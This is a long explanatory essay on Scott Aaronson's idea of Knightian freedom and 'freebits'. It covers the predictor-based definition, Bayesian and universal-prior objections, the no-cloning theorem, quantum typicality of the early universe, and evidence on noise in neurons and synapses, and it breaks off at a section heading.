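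An experiment with an urn, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, shows that people treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of odds justifies both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, while that of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so someone who judges each bet by its lowest possible probability of winning will make both choices.

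The experiment doesn't prove that these people are reasoning well. They may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, which would explain their choices without any new theory of probability.

### The formal definition

Aaronson uses *Knightian freedom* to mean that an outside observer cannot predict a system, even probabilistically. His tentative formal definition describes a contest between a system S and a predictor P. Some of the contest's terms must be settled beforehand.

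| Term | Meaning | Example for a human being |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class, C | What the predictor knows about the system in advance | All members of *Homo sapiens* |
| Allowed interventions | What the predictor may do to the system | Interviews and brain scans, but not killing |
| Screenable inputs, I | Incoming signals that the predictor also receives | Signals from the eyes and ears, hormone levels |
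| Observable behaviours, B | What the predictor must forecast | Words and decisions |

The list of allowed interventions must include some, since even walking past someone changes her state slightly, but not all, because a predictor could then kill its subject and correctly forecast that she will lie still. The reference class matters because the task would be trivial for a predictor that started with a perfect copy of its subject. The predictor must also receive the same inputs as the subject, since otherwise its forecasts might fail merely because she had heard some news that it lacked. The choice of behaviours matters less. A machine that could forecast a woman's hand movements in every situation could also forecast her speech, because somebody could ask her to translate everything she says into sign language.

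From time 0 to time t, the predictor studies the system. At time t it must produce a rule that takes any future inputs and gives a probability for every possible course of behaviour. Call this forecast E. Aaronson compares it with the "true" distribution D, which is what a godlike intelligence would predict if it knew the exact physical state of the system and its surroundings at time t. The gap between them is the *variation distance*:

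‖E − D‖ = ½ × the sum of |E(x) − D(x)| over all possible behaviours x

If the true chances are 0.93 for tea and 0.07 for coffee, and the forecast is 0.90 and 0.10, the distance is ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03. The distance is 0 for a perfect forecast and never more than 1.

P is a *(t, ε, δ)-predictor* for the class if, for every system in it, the distance is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This second probability covers random inputs that neither the system nor the predictor controls. The class is *mechanistic* if, for every ε and δ above zero, some predictor succeeds after some finite time t, and *free* otherwise.

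Strictly, only classes of systems are free or mechanistic. A class containing only one system in one exact state is always mechanistic, because a predictor could have the right answers built in. We can apply the definition to a woman only by considering a class of many people that includes her, or a class of the many physical states she could be in given the predictor's information.

### A computer with a quantum device

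The tea-ordering program fits this definition of mechanistic. The allowed interventions include reading the computer's memory and disks and tapping its input ports, none of which harms the computer. The predictor can therefore run its own copy of the program and calculate the odds wherever the program calls its quantum device, so E and D agree that the chance of tea is 0.93.

The definition has a technical problem because it covers the whole future, and no engineer knows a device's odds perfectly. Suppose the real chance of tea is 0.9301 and the forecast is 0.93. For one order, the distance is only 0.0001. But over endless mornings, the proportion of tea would settle at 0.9301 under one distribution and 0.93 under the other, so the distance between the two distributions over endless histories is 1, the maximum. The computer would therefore count as free because of a tiny measurement error.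 Aaronson mentions a variant that avoids this by requiring the predictor to forecast only up to some large but finite time. Over 100 orders, the distance is then at most 0.01, and better measurements can reduce it further.

### A person with unknown odds

Suppose a class of people will each answer yes or no to a question. Each person's true chance of saying yes is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and no allowed intervention can narrow the range, but the predictor must still give a single number. With two possible answers, the variation distance is the difference between the forecast and the true chance of a yes. A forecast of 0.6 would be off by 0.3 if the true chance were 0.3. The best forecast is 0.5, which can be off by as much as 0.2. No predictor can therefore guarantee an error below 0.1, so the class is free.

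The errors grow over a series of decisions. If a predictor gives 0.5 for each of ten separate answers when the true chance is always 0.7, the distance for the whole series is about 0.48. For a hundred answers, it is about 0.96.

The condition that "no allowed intervention can narrow the range" requires more than unpredictability on a single occasion. If a woman's chance of saying yes stayed at 0.62, a predictor could watch her answer 2,500 similar questions and estimate that chance to within about one percentage point. She meets the condition only if her chance of saying yes changes from one decision to the next in a way that neither her past answers nor a scan of her brain reveals.

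### Weak points in the definition

Two people could agree about all the physics and still disagree about whether humans are free, if they allow the predictor different interventions. The hardest case is an operation in which a surgeon replaces a brain's neurons one at a time with microchips that do the same job, so that the predictor need only simulate the chips. Aaronson excludes this operation because he wants to know whether the original brain was predictable, and part of that question is whether the biological details the surgeon discarded mattered. The exclusion is sensible, but someone must then judge which changes leave the subject intact.

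Whether a system counts as free can also depend on which inputs the predictor shares. Even a thermostat counts as free if it responds to a secret radio signal that the predictor can't receive. Aaronson therefore wants the predictor to share as many inputs as possible. He leaves out the exact quantum state of every photon that strikes the brain, because nobody knows how to monitor those states without something as drastic as the surgeon's operation.

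The definition sets no limit on the observation time t or on how long the predictor takes to calculate. A human being would count as mechanistic even if the predictor had to study her for 10^100 years first. Aaronson points out that a machine that needed 20 years of observation to forecast the next five seconds would hardly threaten anyone's freedom, but he mostly sets the problem aside.

The "true" distribution causes more trouble. In Bohm's theory, a system's exact state includes the positions of its particles, and these determine which drink the tea program will order tomorrow. The true distribution would give that drink a probability of 1, while the best physically possible forecast would still give tea a probability of 0.93. An ordinary computer with a quantum device would therefore count as free. To avoid this, the exact state has to mean the quantum state alone.

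Aaronson could justify leaving out the positions with a principle he stated on his blog, that a determining cause doesn't count unless physics allows somebody to use it to make a prediction. But the same principle seems to rule out quantum states that nobody can learn, which his account of human freedom needs. Perhaps the difference is that someone who prepares a qubit knows its state and can check it, whereas in Bohm's theory nobody ever knows a particle's position that precisely. The formal definition doesn't include this distinction.

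It also assumes that exact odds exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes processes whose frequencies vary between two limits without ever settling, so the limits themselves may be the best description. Such a process might have no true distribution to compare with a forecast. Knightian freedom in Aaronson's formal sense means that nobody can find out the odds, which is a weaker claim than saying that no odds exist.

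### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians represent uncertainty with a single probability, which a rational person updates by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. The strictest Bayesians think this is the only sensible way, and that someone who reports a range from 0.3 to 0.7 hasn't yet thought enough to settle on a number.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationality forum LessWrong, made this objection in *Quotes and Notes on Scott Aaronson’s “The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine”* (2013), a discussion thread there about the essay. He argued that probability is in the mind. For example, he roughly estimated a 20 per cent chance that 103,993 is prime. The number is prime, and his estimate described only his own ignorance. He described Knightian uncertainty as what he felt when he tried to forecast the arrival of advanced AI and got a different answer each time. He thought it was a mistake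 to turn that confusion into a physical ingredient of the brain, and said that anyone who has to act must convert it into betting odds anyway.

Aaronson replied that quantum mechanics makes it harder to separate a mind's ignorance from facts about the world. One machine might prepare qubits in state 0 or state 1 with equal odds, and another in plus or minus with equal odds. Both machines' qubits have the same density matrix, so no measurement on them could reveal which machine made them. There is more than one way to divide the description into physical fact and ignorance, and no experiment favours one over another. He added that if the laws of physics prevent everyone from learning a fact, he doesn't much care whether the unknowability is a property of the fact or of the mind.

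The demand for betting odds rests on Dutch book arguments. Suppose a woman will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if there is life on Mars, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if there isn't. A bookmaker who sells her both makes 10p whatever astronomers discover. People whose prices obey the rules of probability are safe from this. But the argument produces a single probability only if she will take at least one side of every bet. If she will buy the first ticket for up to 30p, sell it for 70p or more, and do nothing in between, the bookmaker still can't guarantee a profit from her.

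Another critic in the thread replied that refusing a bet is making a different bet, and that it would be stupid to turn down an even chance of winning a thousand times the stake. Aaronson answered that real people are averse to risk. This answer is weak, because the standard theory can handle risk aversion by changing how much people value their winnings. A better answer is that people who use a range of probabilities can still accept good bets. Someone whose range is 0.3 to 0.7 would accept the critic's bet, because it is favourable at every probability in the range. She holds back only when a bet is favourable at some of those probabilities and unfavourable at others.

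She may still have to choose between two actions when doing nothing isn't possible. One proposed rule is to pick the action whose expected result is best in the worst case. The LessWrong post *Knightian uncertainty* rejects this rule, and its author reports having shown earlier that an ordinary Bayesian can behave as the rule's defender recommends. If so, cautious behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether a person has one probability in mind or many.

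### Where do the first odds come from?

People can use Bayes' rule to revise their probabilities, but they need some to begin with, called *priors*. Two people can have the same evidence, reason perfectly and still disagree because they started from different priors. Some economists assume that all rational people share the same prior. Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people share a prior, and their opinions on a question are common knowledge between them, those opinions must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

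Aaronson finds this so unlike real life that he asks why anybody took the assumption seriously. One defence is that if Alice had been born as Bob, she would have had Bob's prior, and an accident of birth shouldn't affect her view of the universe. Aaronson replies that the two would first have to agree on whom they might have been. Alice might include all human beings, and Bob only those who can follow the argument. Deciding which of them is right would require a viewpoint above both, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

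The principle of *maximum entropy*, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes championed, selects as a prior the most noncommittal distribution that fits the evidence. But what counts as noncommittal can depend on how someone describes the problem. Suppose a scientist knows only that ice stays in a cloud for between one and two hours. If she spreads her probability evenly over the times, the chance that it stays for less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If she instead spreads her probability evenly over the ice's rates of fall, which are inversely proportional to the times, the chance is 2/3.

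A commenter in *Quotes and Notes* proposed a more careful use of symmetry. A superintelligence that knew everything about a person's brain except the state of one qubit could treat every possible state as equally likely and calculate the odds of each decision. Aaronson answered that an equally rational observer might adjust the odds after learning that a similar person elsewhere had chosen differently, and that small disagreements would grow if thousands of qubits were involved. The commenter replied that news about someone else's qubit provides no information about this one.

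The commenter seems right about how to bet. In the example of the person with unknown odds, symmetry suggests a forecast of 0.5, and nobody could recommend a better one. But if the true chance is 0.7, that forecast is still wrong by 0.2. Aaronson said he would use Bayesian methods if forced at gunpoint to bet, but his definition concerns whether anyone could get the odds right, and a sensible guess doesn't settle that.

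It is hard to see, though, how an experiment could distinguish Knightian uncertainty from ordinary chance, since either could produce a run of unpredictable answers. Aaronson admitted in the thread that he knows no way to prove that an uncertainty is Knightian. Showing that it isn't would be easier. Scientists would need a model that gives the probability of any event, tests showing that those probabilities are calibrated, and evidence that they come from quantum events rather than mere ignorance. Physicists have already done this for many systems of atoms and molecules. Aaronson added that, as a teenager, he would have thought it just as impossible to prove that an event is truly a matter of chance, until he learned of Bell's theorem. A future theory might therefore require Knightian uncertainty, much as quantum mechanics requires probabilities, though no current theory does.

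### The universal prior

Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, offers a candidate for the one correct prior. A person's yes-or-no decisions can be written as a string of 1s and 0s. The *universal prior* covers every program in some fixed language that could generate such a string, including programs that toss coins. It gives a program n bits long a starting weight proportional to 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. After each decision, the predictor shifts weight towards the programs that gave that decision a high probability.

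This works well in the long run. Suppose a deterministic program 1,000 bits long generates the decisions. Its starting weight is at least 2^−1000, so the predictor gives the actual sequence of decisions, however long, a probability of at least 2^−1000. Each time the predictor gives the correct next decision a chance of one half or less, that probability at least halves, so this can happen no more than 1,000 times in the person's life. If the program instead makes random choices, the predictor eventually does about as well as someone who knew the program from the start. A Bayesian could conclude that any behaviour the universal prior fails to predict is random, and that there is no Knightian uncertainty.

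Aaronson considers a reply based on sequences that no program can generate. In one such sequence, each bit is the opposite of the one to which the universal predictor gives the higher probability. The sequence follows an exact rule, but the predictor never distinguishes it from noise.

A related idea concerns the difference between structure and noise. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is small for the first million binary digits of π and almost always close to a million for a million coin tosses. These examples suggest that every string is either patterned or random, but this is false. To see why, describe x in two steps. First give a program that lists a set of strings A containing x, then say which member of A is x, which takes about log₂|A| bits. The *sophistication* of x is the smallest K(A) for which this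 description is almost as short as possible:

K(A) + log₂|A| ≤ K(x) + c

Here c is a small allowance. For the digits of π, A can contain x alone, and a short program can list A. For coin tosses, A can contain every string of the same length, and a short program can list that set too. Both kinds of string are therefore unsophisticated. But mathematicians have proved that some strings n bits long, which are neither simple patterns nor plain noise, have a sophistication close to n, so almost all of their shortest description consists of structure.

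Constructing such strings requires uncomputable processes, which Aaronson is very reluctant to put into physics, so he prefers to reply that human lives are short. The universal predictor might make as many serious mistakes as there are bits in the program it has to learn, and there is no way to be sure that it has finished learning. If a brain's program takes 10^14 bits, roughly one for each synapse, that comes to about 40,000 bits for every second of an 80-year life. A person could therefore keep doing things the predictor failed to predict until she died, and only someone who lived for ever might eventually become predictable.

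This answers the claim that the universal prior already supplies the right odds, since a predictor that is still learning the odds doesn't yet have them. But the answer holds only if the predictor is limited to watching from outside. Aaronson's definition also allows harmless scans, and if those 10^14 bits are ordinary facts about synapses, a good enough scanner could read them all quickly. To stay unpredictable, a person would need some bits that no harmless scan could read, and Aaronson looks for them in unknown quantum states left over from the early universe.

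## Quantum states that cannot be copied, and the idea of freebits

A scanner could measure and record the strength of a synapse without changing it. It can't do this with a qubit in an unknown state, because measuring a qubit gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the original amplitudes. The scanner would have to make many copies of the qubit and measure only the copies, but quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown state.

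### Why no machine can copy a qubit

Suppose a machine takes in a qubit and a blank qubit, and copies 0 and 1 by turning 0 and a blank into 00, and 1 and a blank into 11. Quantum evolution is *linear*, which means that if the machine turns A into A′ and B into B′, it turns any superposition of A and B into the same superposition of A′ and B′. A qubit with amplitude a for 0 and b for 1 must therefore come out as a pair with amplitude a for 00 and b for 11.

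A process that copies 0 and 1 correctly would turn a qubit with amplitudes a for 0 and b for 1 into a pair with amplitude a for 00 and b for 11. Two true copies would instead have amplitude a² for 00, ab for 01, ab for 10 and b² for 11, because the amplitudes of separate qubits multiply. The two states can match only if ab = 0, which means that the original was simply 0 or simply 1. No process can therefore copy every qubit state, a result called the *no-cloning theorem*. For a qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, measuring two true copies would give one 0 and one 1 about 46% of the time, while the pair produced by the process would always give matching results.

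| Result for the pair | Amplitude from the machine | Amplitude for two true copies |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The machine's two qubits always give matching results, whereas two true copies would disagree 46 per cent of the time. The machine has entangled the second qubit with the first instead of copying it. The entanglement also spoils the original, which now gives plus half the time instead of 98 per cent of the time, as it would if an air molecule had bounced off it.

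An engineer could redesign the machine to copy plus and minus, but it would then fail on 0 and 1. Imperfect copying is possible. The best machine for a completely unknown qubit uses up the original and makes two copies, each of which passes a test for the original state five times in six.

A coin under a cup is either heads or tails, so a machine could copy its state perfectly. Hidden classical information like this therefore can't give a person Knightian freedom. Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* quotes Aaronson's conclusion that freebits would have to stay in quantum form until the brain amplified them, since otherwise a machine could copy them without disturbing anything.

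In *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, an after-dinner talk to quantum cryptographers, Aaronson (2016) called quantum information "private", unlike the kind that a fax machine can send anywhere. He also said that this privacy is limited, because a measurement can be made with hardly any damage if someone who knew the system's state could predict the result almost with certainty. For example, a qubit that gives 0 in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 barely changes when someone checks that it is 0. The theorem therefore offers little protection to facts that the system's state almost determines, such as whether a nerve cell is firing.

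Being impossible to copy is also not enough to make a system unpredictable. The program that orders tea may contain a qubit that outsiders could not copy, but its engineers know how they prepared it and can give the exact probability of each measurement outcome.

### Freestates and freebits

In an appendix to his essay, Aaronson defines a *freestate* as a convex set of density matrices. It describes a quantum system in the way a set of probabilities describes the untested coin. A *freebit* is a qubit for which the most complete description that physics allows is a freestate rather than a single density matrix.

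Suppose a qubit could have amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.6 and −0.8, or be in any mixture of these two states, and nobody can assign probabilities to these possibilities. The density matrices of all these states have 0.36 and 0.64 on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries are 0.48 for the first state, −0.48 for the second, and between these values for a mixture.

| Share of the first state | Off-diagonal entry | Chance of 0 | Chance of plus |
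|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 3/4 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0 | −0.48 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

If something in the brain responded to whether this qubit was 0 or 1, the result would be ordinary chance, with odds anyone could know. If it responded instead to whether the qubit was plus or minus, the uncertainty would be Knightian, because a predictor could say only that the chance of plus was between 2 and 98 per cent.

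Decision theorists also use convex sets of this kind, which they call credal sets. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) applies them to a person who is unsure what state a system is in, perhaps because she doesn't know how it started out. Her uncertainty may only reflect what she happens to know, whereas Aaronson needs uncertainty that nobody could have reduced.

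A Bayesian will reply that the set is unnecessary, because she can average the density matrices of the possible states, weighted by their prior probabilities, to get one ordinary density matrix. Equal weights on the two states above give the middle row of the table, which is also the result of complete decoherence. Chen and Tumulka (2024) note in *Typical Quantum States of the Universe are Observationally Indistinguishable* that, for systems of any size, a state chosen at random and the averaged density matrix give exactly the same probabilities for every observation.

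The dispute is then about whether the qubits' origin justifies the weights. If some process really does produce the two states equally often and independently, her even odds are right, and the qubits are ordinary random ones. Otherwise, even odds are only a sensible bet, as they were for the person with unknown odds.

### Past macroscopic determinants

A state isn't a freebit just because nobody knows it. Aaronson illustrates this with a laser whose behaviour has drifted. Suppose its polarisation turns by ten degrees for every degree that the laboratory warms up, and nobody has looked at the thermometer. Nobody then knows the polarisation of the next photon or can copy it. But anyone could have worked out the polarisation by reading the thermometer, without disturbing the laser. If the room had warmed by three degrees, the polarisation would have turned by 30 degrees, and the photon would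 have a cos² 30° = 75 per cent chance of passing a filter set at the original angle.

The temperature here is what Aaronson calls a *past macroscopic determinant*, an earlier classical fact that a predictor could have measured without disturbance and used to calculate the odds. Familiar examples of quantum chance also have one. For instance, the probability that a radium atom will decay today follows from the fact that it is radium.

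A reader of Aaronson's blog asked about a photon on Earth whose entangled partner an alien scientist has already measured, too far away for any signal to have reached Earth. The alien may know what result someone on Earth will get, though nobody on Earth could have found out. The photon still isn't a freebit, because to people on Earth the two results are equally likely whatever the alien does, and those odds follow from how the source produced the pair.

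To see why Aaronson needs the early universe, suppose nobody knows a photon's state because nobody knew the state of the atom that emitted it. The atom's state may have depended on an earlier photon, and so on into the past. If a classical fact settled the odds at any stage, a predictor could have recorded it, and whatever came later was ordinary chance. The photon's state is more than ordinary chance only if its history contains no such fact. The ignorance then goes back to the initial state of the universe, which nobody could have prepared or recorded beforehand.

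Under this definition, only its history sets a freebit apart, so no measurement can identify one. A photon from a well-understood laser and a photon from the early universe could have the same polarisation and the same odds of passing any filter.

Aaronson listed three conditions that must all hold for the picture to work. Quantum states must be able to reach us from the Big Bang without a classical intermediary screening them off. They must then affect nerve cells with few side effects and quickly enough to influence a decision. And a future quantum theory of gravity must not rule out freebits in the initial state.

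### The oldest light

Aaronson's main candidate for a carrier of freebits is the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Each cubic centimetre of space contains about 400 of its photons, and many have travelled for nearly 14 billion years without interacting with anything. Such a photon could keep its polarisation undisturbed until it struck something on Earth.

One difficulty is that the light isn't quite old enough. It dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when the universe had cooled enough for electrons and nuclei to form atoms. Until then, the photons scattered constantly off free electrons in a hot plasma. Andrew Foland, commenting on Aaronson's blog, objected that physicists understand this plasma well in classical terms, which makes it look like the drifting laser. If the plasma's temperature and motion fixed the odds for every photon that left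 it, the light could not carry any earlier freebits to us.

Aaronson answered that he had worried about this a great deal, but distrusted any argument that a system contains no interesting information because it is thermal. Stephen Hawking had argued similarly that the radiation from a black hole carries no trace of what fell in, and later theoretical work suggests he was wrong. The background radiation also varies slightly from place to place at every scale. The largest variations helped form the structure of the universe, and Aaronson thought it would be amusing if the smallest affected what someone eats for breakfast. He accepted that a detailed study of the plasma could rule this out, and said that the background could not then carry freebits.

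The comparison with black holes doesn't help him much. If Hawking radiation carries all the information, it does so in correlations among an enormous number of particles, and each particle still looks thermal on its own. Measuring a single such photon gives outcomes with known probabilities, so the photon isn't a freebit. For the correlations to matter, a brain would have to respond to the joint state of a vast number of photons.

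Aaronson also raises the case of a person in a deep mine, where the rock blocks the radiation. If her freebits came only from the sky, she would become predictable by going underground, which is hard to believe. She might have taken some down with her, in her food or her body. But warm tissue decoheres most quantum states very quickly, and once a freebit has decohered, a good enough scan could read it, like the coin under the cup.

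Neutrinos would avoid both problems, because they have travelled freely since about one second after the Big Bang and pass through rock. But they pass through brains just as easily, and Foland pointed out that anything able to get through the plasma would hardly interact with the matter in our heads. Aaronson agreed, and was wary of dark matter for the same reason. If dark matter affected ordinary matter often enough to supply freebits, someone should have detected it already.

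### What a typical initial state would predict

Results known as *typicality* are a problem for freebits, no matter what carries them. *The Maximal Entanglement Limit in Statistical and High Energy Physics* (2026) traces the idea back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a single quantum state of a large isolated system will usually look thermal to anyone who measures only its large-scale properties.

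Chen and Tumulka give an example with spins, which are qubits that can be up or down. If someone picks the state of a single spin at random, there is a 10 per cent chance that the state gives "up" a probability of 90 per cent or more. If she instead picks a joint state of a great many spins at random and looks only at the first spin, the chance of "up" will almost always be close to 50 per cent, because nearly all the joint states are highly entangled. She can therefore give the odds for the first spin very accurately while knowing almost nothing about the joint state.

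The general theorem concerns the number of perfectly distinguishable states a system has, which is called its dimension, d. For any chosen result of any measurement, all but a fraction ε of the possible states give that result a probability within

1 ÷ √(ε × d)

of the average. A set of 100 qubits has a dimension of about 10^30. For all but one in a million of their joint states, the probability of a given result is therefore within a trillionth of the average. *The foundations of statistical mechanics from entanglement* shows that something similar holds when the state of the universe has to satisfy a constraint of any kind. Almost every state that satisfies it gives a small part of the universe the same density matrix.

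Chen and Tumulka apply the theorem to the beginning of the universe. They assume the *Past Hypothesis*, which holds that the universe started in a state of very low entropy. They also assume that this state was typical of those that fit the description. The space of such states might have a dimension of, for example, 10^(10^80). In a space that large, no observation could reveal anything substantial about which state was the real one. Earlier results had shown only that nobody can measure an unknown state precisely, while this theorem rules out even a rough measurement.

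This means that the initial state is even more private than Aaronson supposed, but that helps freebits less than it seems to, because nearly all the candidates lead to the same odds for everything. Someone who knew only the Past Hypothesis could use the same records to give almost exactly the same odds as someone who knew the initial state.

In classical physics, by contrast, half the exact states of a coin and a hand might produce heads and the other half tails, so knowing the state only roughly isn't enough to predict the result. *Similarities and differences of typicality in quantum and classical systems* (2025) finds that typicality should still hold in classical systems for large-scale quantities, but not for the behaviour of a few particles. Classical details can therefore affect the result, but a scanner could in principle read them, unlike the quantum details of the initial state,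 which make almost no difference in a typical state.

A defender of freebits can question what "typical" means here. The theorem gives every possible state equal weight, but Aaronson argues that nobody may have grounds for any particular weighting. Some joint states of 100 qubits aren't entangled at all, and in those the first qubit's odds could be anything. If the set of possible initial states includes exceptions like these, and nobody can say how unlikely they are, the theorem doesn't settle the odds. This position is consistent, but physicists use the same equal weighting to explain why gases spread out and coffee cools. Anyone who accepts it for coffee but not for the qubits that reach people's brains needs a reason to treat them differently.

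### Was the early universe random?

Aaronson also considers a simpler objection, based on an argument by the physicist Victor Stenger. Responding to theological claims that the Big Bang was arranged in advance, Stenger argued in *Quantum Gods* (2009) that the early universe was so hot that its state was random. If so, anything left over from that time would contribute only ordinary chance.

Aaronson begins his reply by arguing that if the initial state had been random in every respect, the universe would almost certainly have started in equilibrium, with no difference between past and future. Matter and radiation did start close to equilibrium, but gravity did not. Gravity pulls matter into clumps, so a hot gas spread almost perfectly evenly through space has far less entropy than it could have. Roger Penrose proposed that the Weyl curvature, a measure of gravitational distortion, was zero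 at the start, and *Strong Determinism* (2022) gives this proposal as a simple example of the Past Hypothesis. Aaronson adds that the hot-gas picture may leave out whatever quantum gravity, which still has no accepted theory, contributed in the earliest moments.

The appeal to entropy answers this objection, because the early universe was plainly not random in every respect, but it doesn't answer Chen and Tumulka, whose argument already assumes low entropy. In their account, entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the dimension, so low entropy means fewer possible states, but their illustrative figure for the low-entropy case is still 10^(10^80). The early universe could have been exceptionally smooth and still typical in every finer detail. The only remaining hope for a defender of freebits is an exception in quantum gravity, and none has been identified yet.

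### A law for the initial state

A future theory might instead fix the initial state completely. James Hartle and Stephen Hawking's no-boundary proposal, for instance, gives a rule for determining the quantum state of the whole universe, and Aaronson thinks it would probably leave no room for freebits. According to Science News, one drawback of his idea is that it rules out any simple theory that fully describes how the universe began. Aaronson answers that established physics gave us no reason to expect such a theory.

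The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen has since developed a proposal of this kind, set out in *The Wentaculus* (2022). Chen suggests that the universe began in the density matrix that gives equal weight to all the pure states that fit the Past Hypothesis, rather than in one of those states. If only two distinguishable states fitted the hypothesis, the matrix would have 0.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Describing the matrix takes no more information than stating the Past Hypothesis, so Chen argues that if the hypothesis is simple enough to be a law of nature, the matrix is too.

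Chen's matrix is the one a Bayesian would get by averaging over the possible initial states, except that a law sets the weights instead of the Bayesian's beliefs. If the law is true, the initial state contains no Knightian uncertainty. But no observation could distinguish a universe that began in Chen's matrix from one that began in a typical pure state, so the case for the law rests largely on its simplicity. Physicists can account for everything known about the early universe without freebits, although the simplest initial state need not be the real one.

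### Not knowing which observer one is

Aaronson's essay mentions another possible source of Knightian uncertainty, which could remain even if physicists knew the initial state exactly. A large enough universe might contain many women with the same memories in identical cafés, some about to order tea and others coffee. A complete description of that universe would include them all, but none of them could work out from it which one she was.

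If there were 100 such women and 93 were about to order tea, each could reasonably put her chance of ordering tea at 93 per cent. With infinitely many women, the proportion depends on the order of counting. Listing one tea-drinker for each coffee-drinker gives a half, and listing two for each gives two-thirds, yet both lists can include everybody. In the 2016 talk, Aaronson complained that if the world contains many copies of a person, she has no principled way to work out her place in the universe from a description of it, or even the probabilities of the different places.

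It isn't clear that this would make her any harder to predict. A scientist sitting beside her in the café doesn't know where in the universe they are either, but can still scan her brain and apply the Born rule. Physicists get accurate odds from that rule every day without having settled how to count distant copies. The scientist would fail only if two of the women matched in every fact that a harmless scan could reveal and still had different odds of ordering tea. Those two women would have to differ in some quantum state that the scan couldn't read, and that state would need to have no past macroscopic determinant, or the scientist could still give the right odds. Uncertainty about which woman she is would therefore make her choice unpredictable only if something very like a freebit were also involved.

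## Whether the brain amplifies quantum events

A freebit could make a woman's choices unpredictable only if her brain amplified its effect into something as large as a spoken word. Aaronson sketches how this might happen. A photon enters her brain, and an electron absorbs it. This slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, a pore in a nerve cell's membrane that lets charged atoms through. The channel opens when it would otherwise have stayed shut, so the cell fires. This causes other cells to fire, and as a result she orders coffee instead of tea.

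Living tissue can amplify a single quantum event, since one photon can trigger an electrical response in a rod cell of the eye. But rods evolved to detect light, and it is much less clear that the cells involved in decisions also respond to single quantum events.

The brain doesn't need to keep anything in superposition for long to amplify a quantum event. A Geiger counter turns one radioactive decay into an audible click, although its parts are warm and decohere almost at once. A freebit has to keep its quantum state only until amplification begins, but the cell must respond to the property whose odds are unknown. The earlier freebit, for example, had amplitudes of 0.6 and either 0.8 or −0.8. If a collision with a water molecule made it decohere before amplification, its chance of plus would be 50 per cent, and amplifying it would produce only ordinary chance.

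### Random ion channels

Nerve cells signal with spikes, jumps in voltage that last about a thousandth of a second. The standard mathematical account of the spike is the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. These equations are deterministic, so Aaronson is mistaken when he writes that they treat the opening and closing of sodium channels as a random process. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never mentioned ion channels.

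Later researchers took the equations to describe channels with several gates. A potassium channel has four gates, and all of them must be open for current to flow. If half of all the gates are open, then in the original equations exactly one sixteenth of the channels conduct. In the random versions, each gate opens and closes by chance. With 160 channels, about ten conduct at any moment, give or take three. With 16 million, about a million conduct, give or take a thousand, or 0.1 per cent. Goldwyn and Shea-Brown (2011), in *The What and Where of Adding Channel Noise to the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations*, explain that the random models approach the original equations as the number of channels grows without limit. Aaronson's description fits these later models, so the correction does not undermine his argument.

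O'Donnell and van Rossum (2014), in *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, simulated patches of squid nerve membrane with channels that open and close at random. Small patches fired spontaneously, but patches larger than about 400 square micrometres (roughly 24,000 sodium and 7,200 potassium channels) almost never did. Potassium channels caused more of the spontaneous spikes than sodium channels, because a potassium channel that closes by chance also raises the voltage.

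Laboratory measurements suggest that this noise is usually small. O'Donnell and van Rossum cite experiments on cultured nerve cells in which the random activity of channels made the voltage fluctuate by less than 0.3 millivolts. *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* puts the fluctuations in millionths of a volt when a cell receives no input, and treats them as negligible. But *The ISI distribution of the stochastic Hodgkin-Huxley neuron* cites evidence that in certain small neurons a single channel can start a spike by opening. Aaronson's photon would therefore be most likely to affect whether a cell fires if the cell were very small or already about to fire.

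### Unreliable synapses

Synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another, are noisier. When a spike arrives, the sending cell may or may not release a packet of chemical transmitter. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* gives average release probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, with experiments in living animals pointing towards the low end. For one kind of synapse in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites about 50 per cent in tissue slices and an estimated 10 per cent in the living brain. At 10 per cent, spikes reaching ten such synapses have about a 35 per cent chance of causing no release at any of them.

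Nolte and colleagues simulated a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the complete state of the simulation and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as those in unrelated runs. Noise at the synapses was enough to cause almost all of this divergence, while noise in the ion channels alone made the runs separate much more slowly. A quantum event therefore seems more likely to influence the brain at a synapse than at a sodium channel.

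The team then removed the randomness and added a single spike to one neuron. The altered run still separated from the original, though more slowly. Even a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond eventually had the same effect. The simulated network is therefore chaotic, meaning it magnifies very small differences.

### Adding spikes to a living brain

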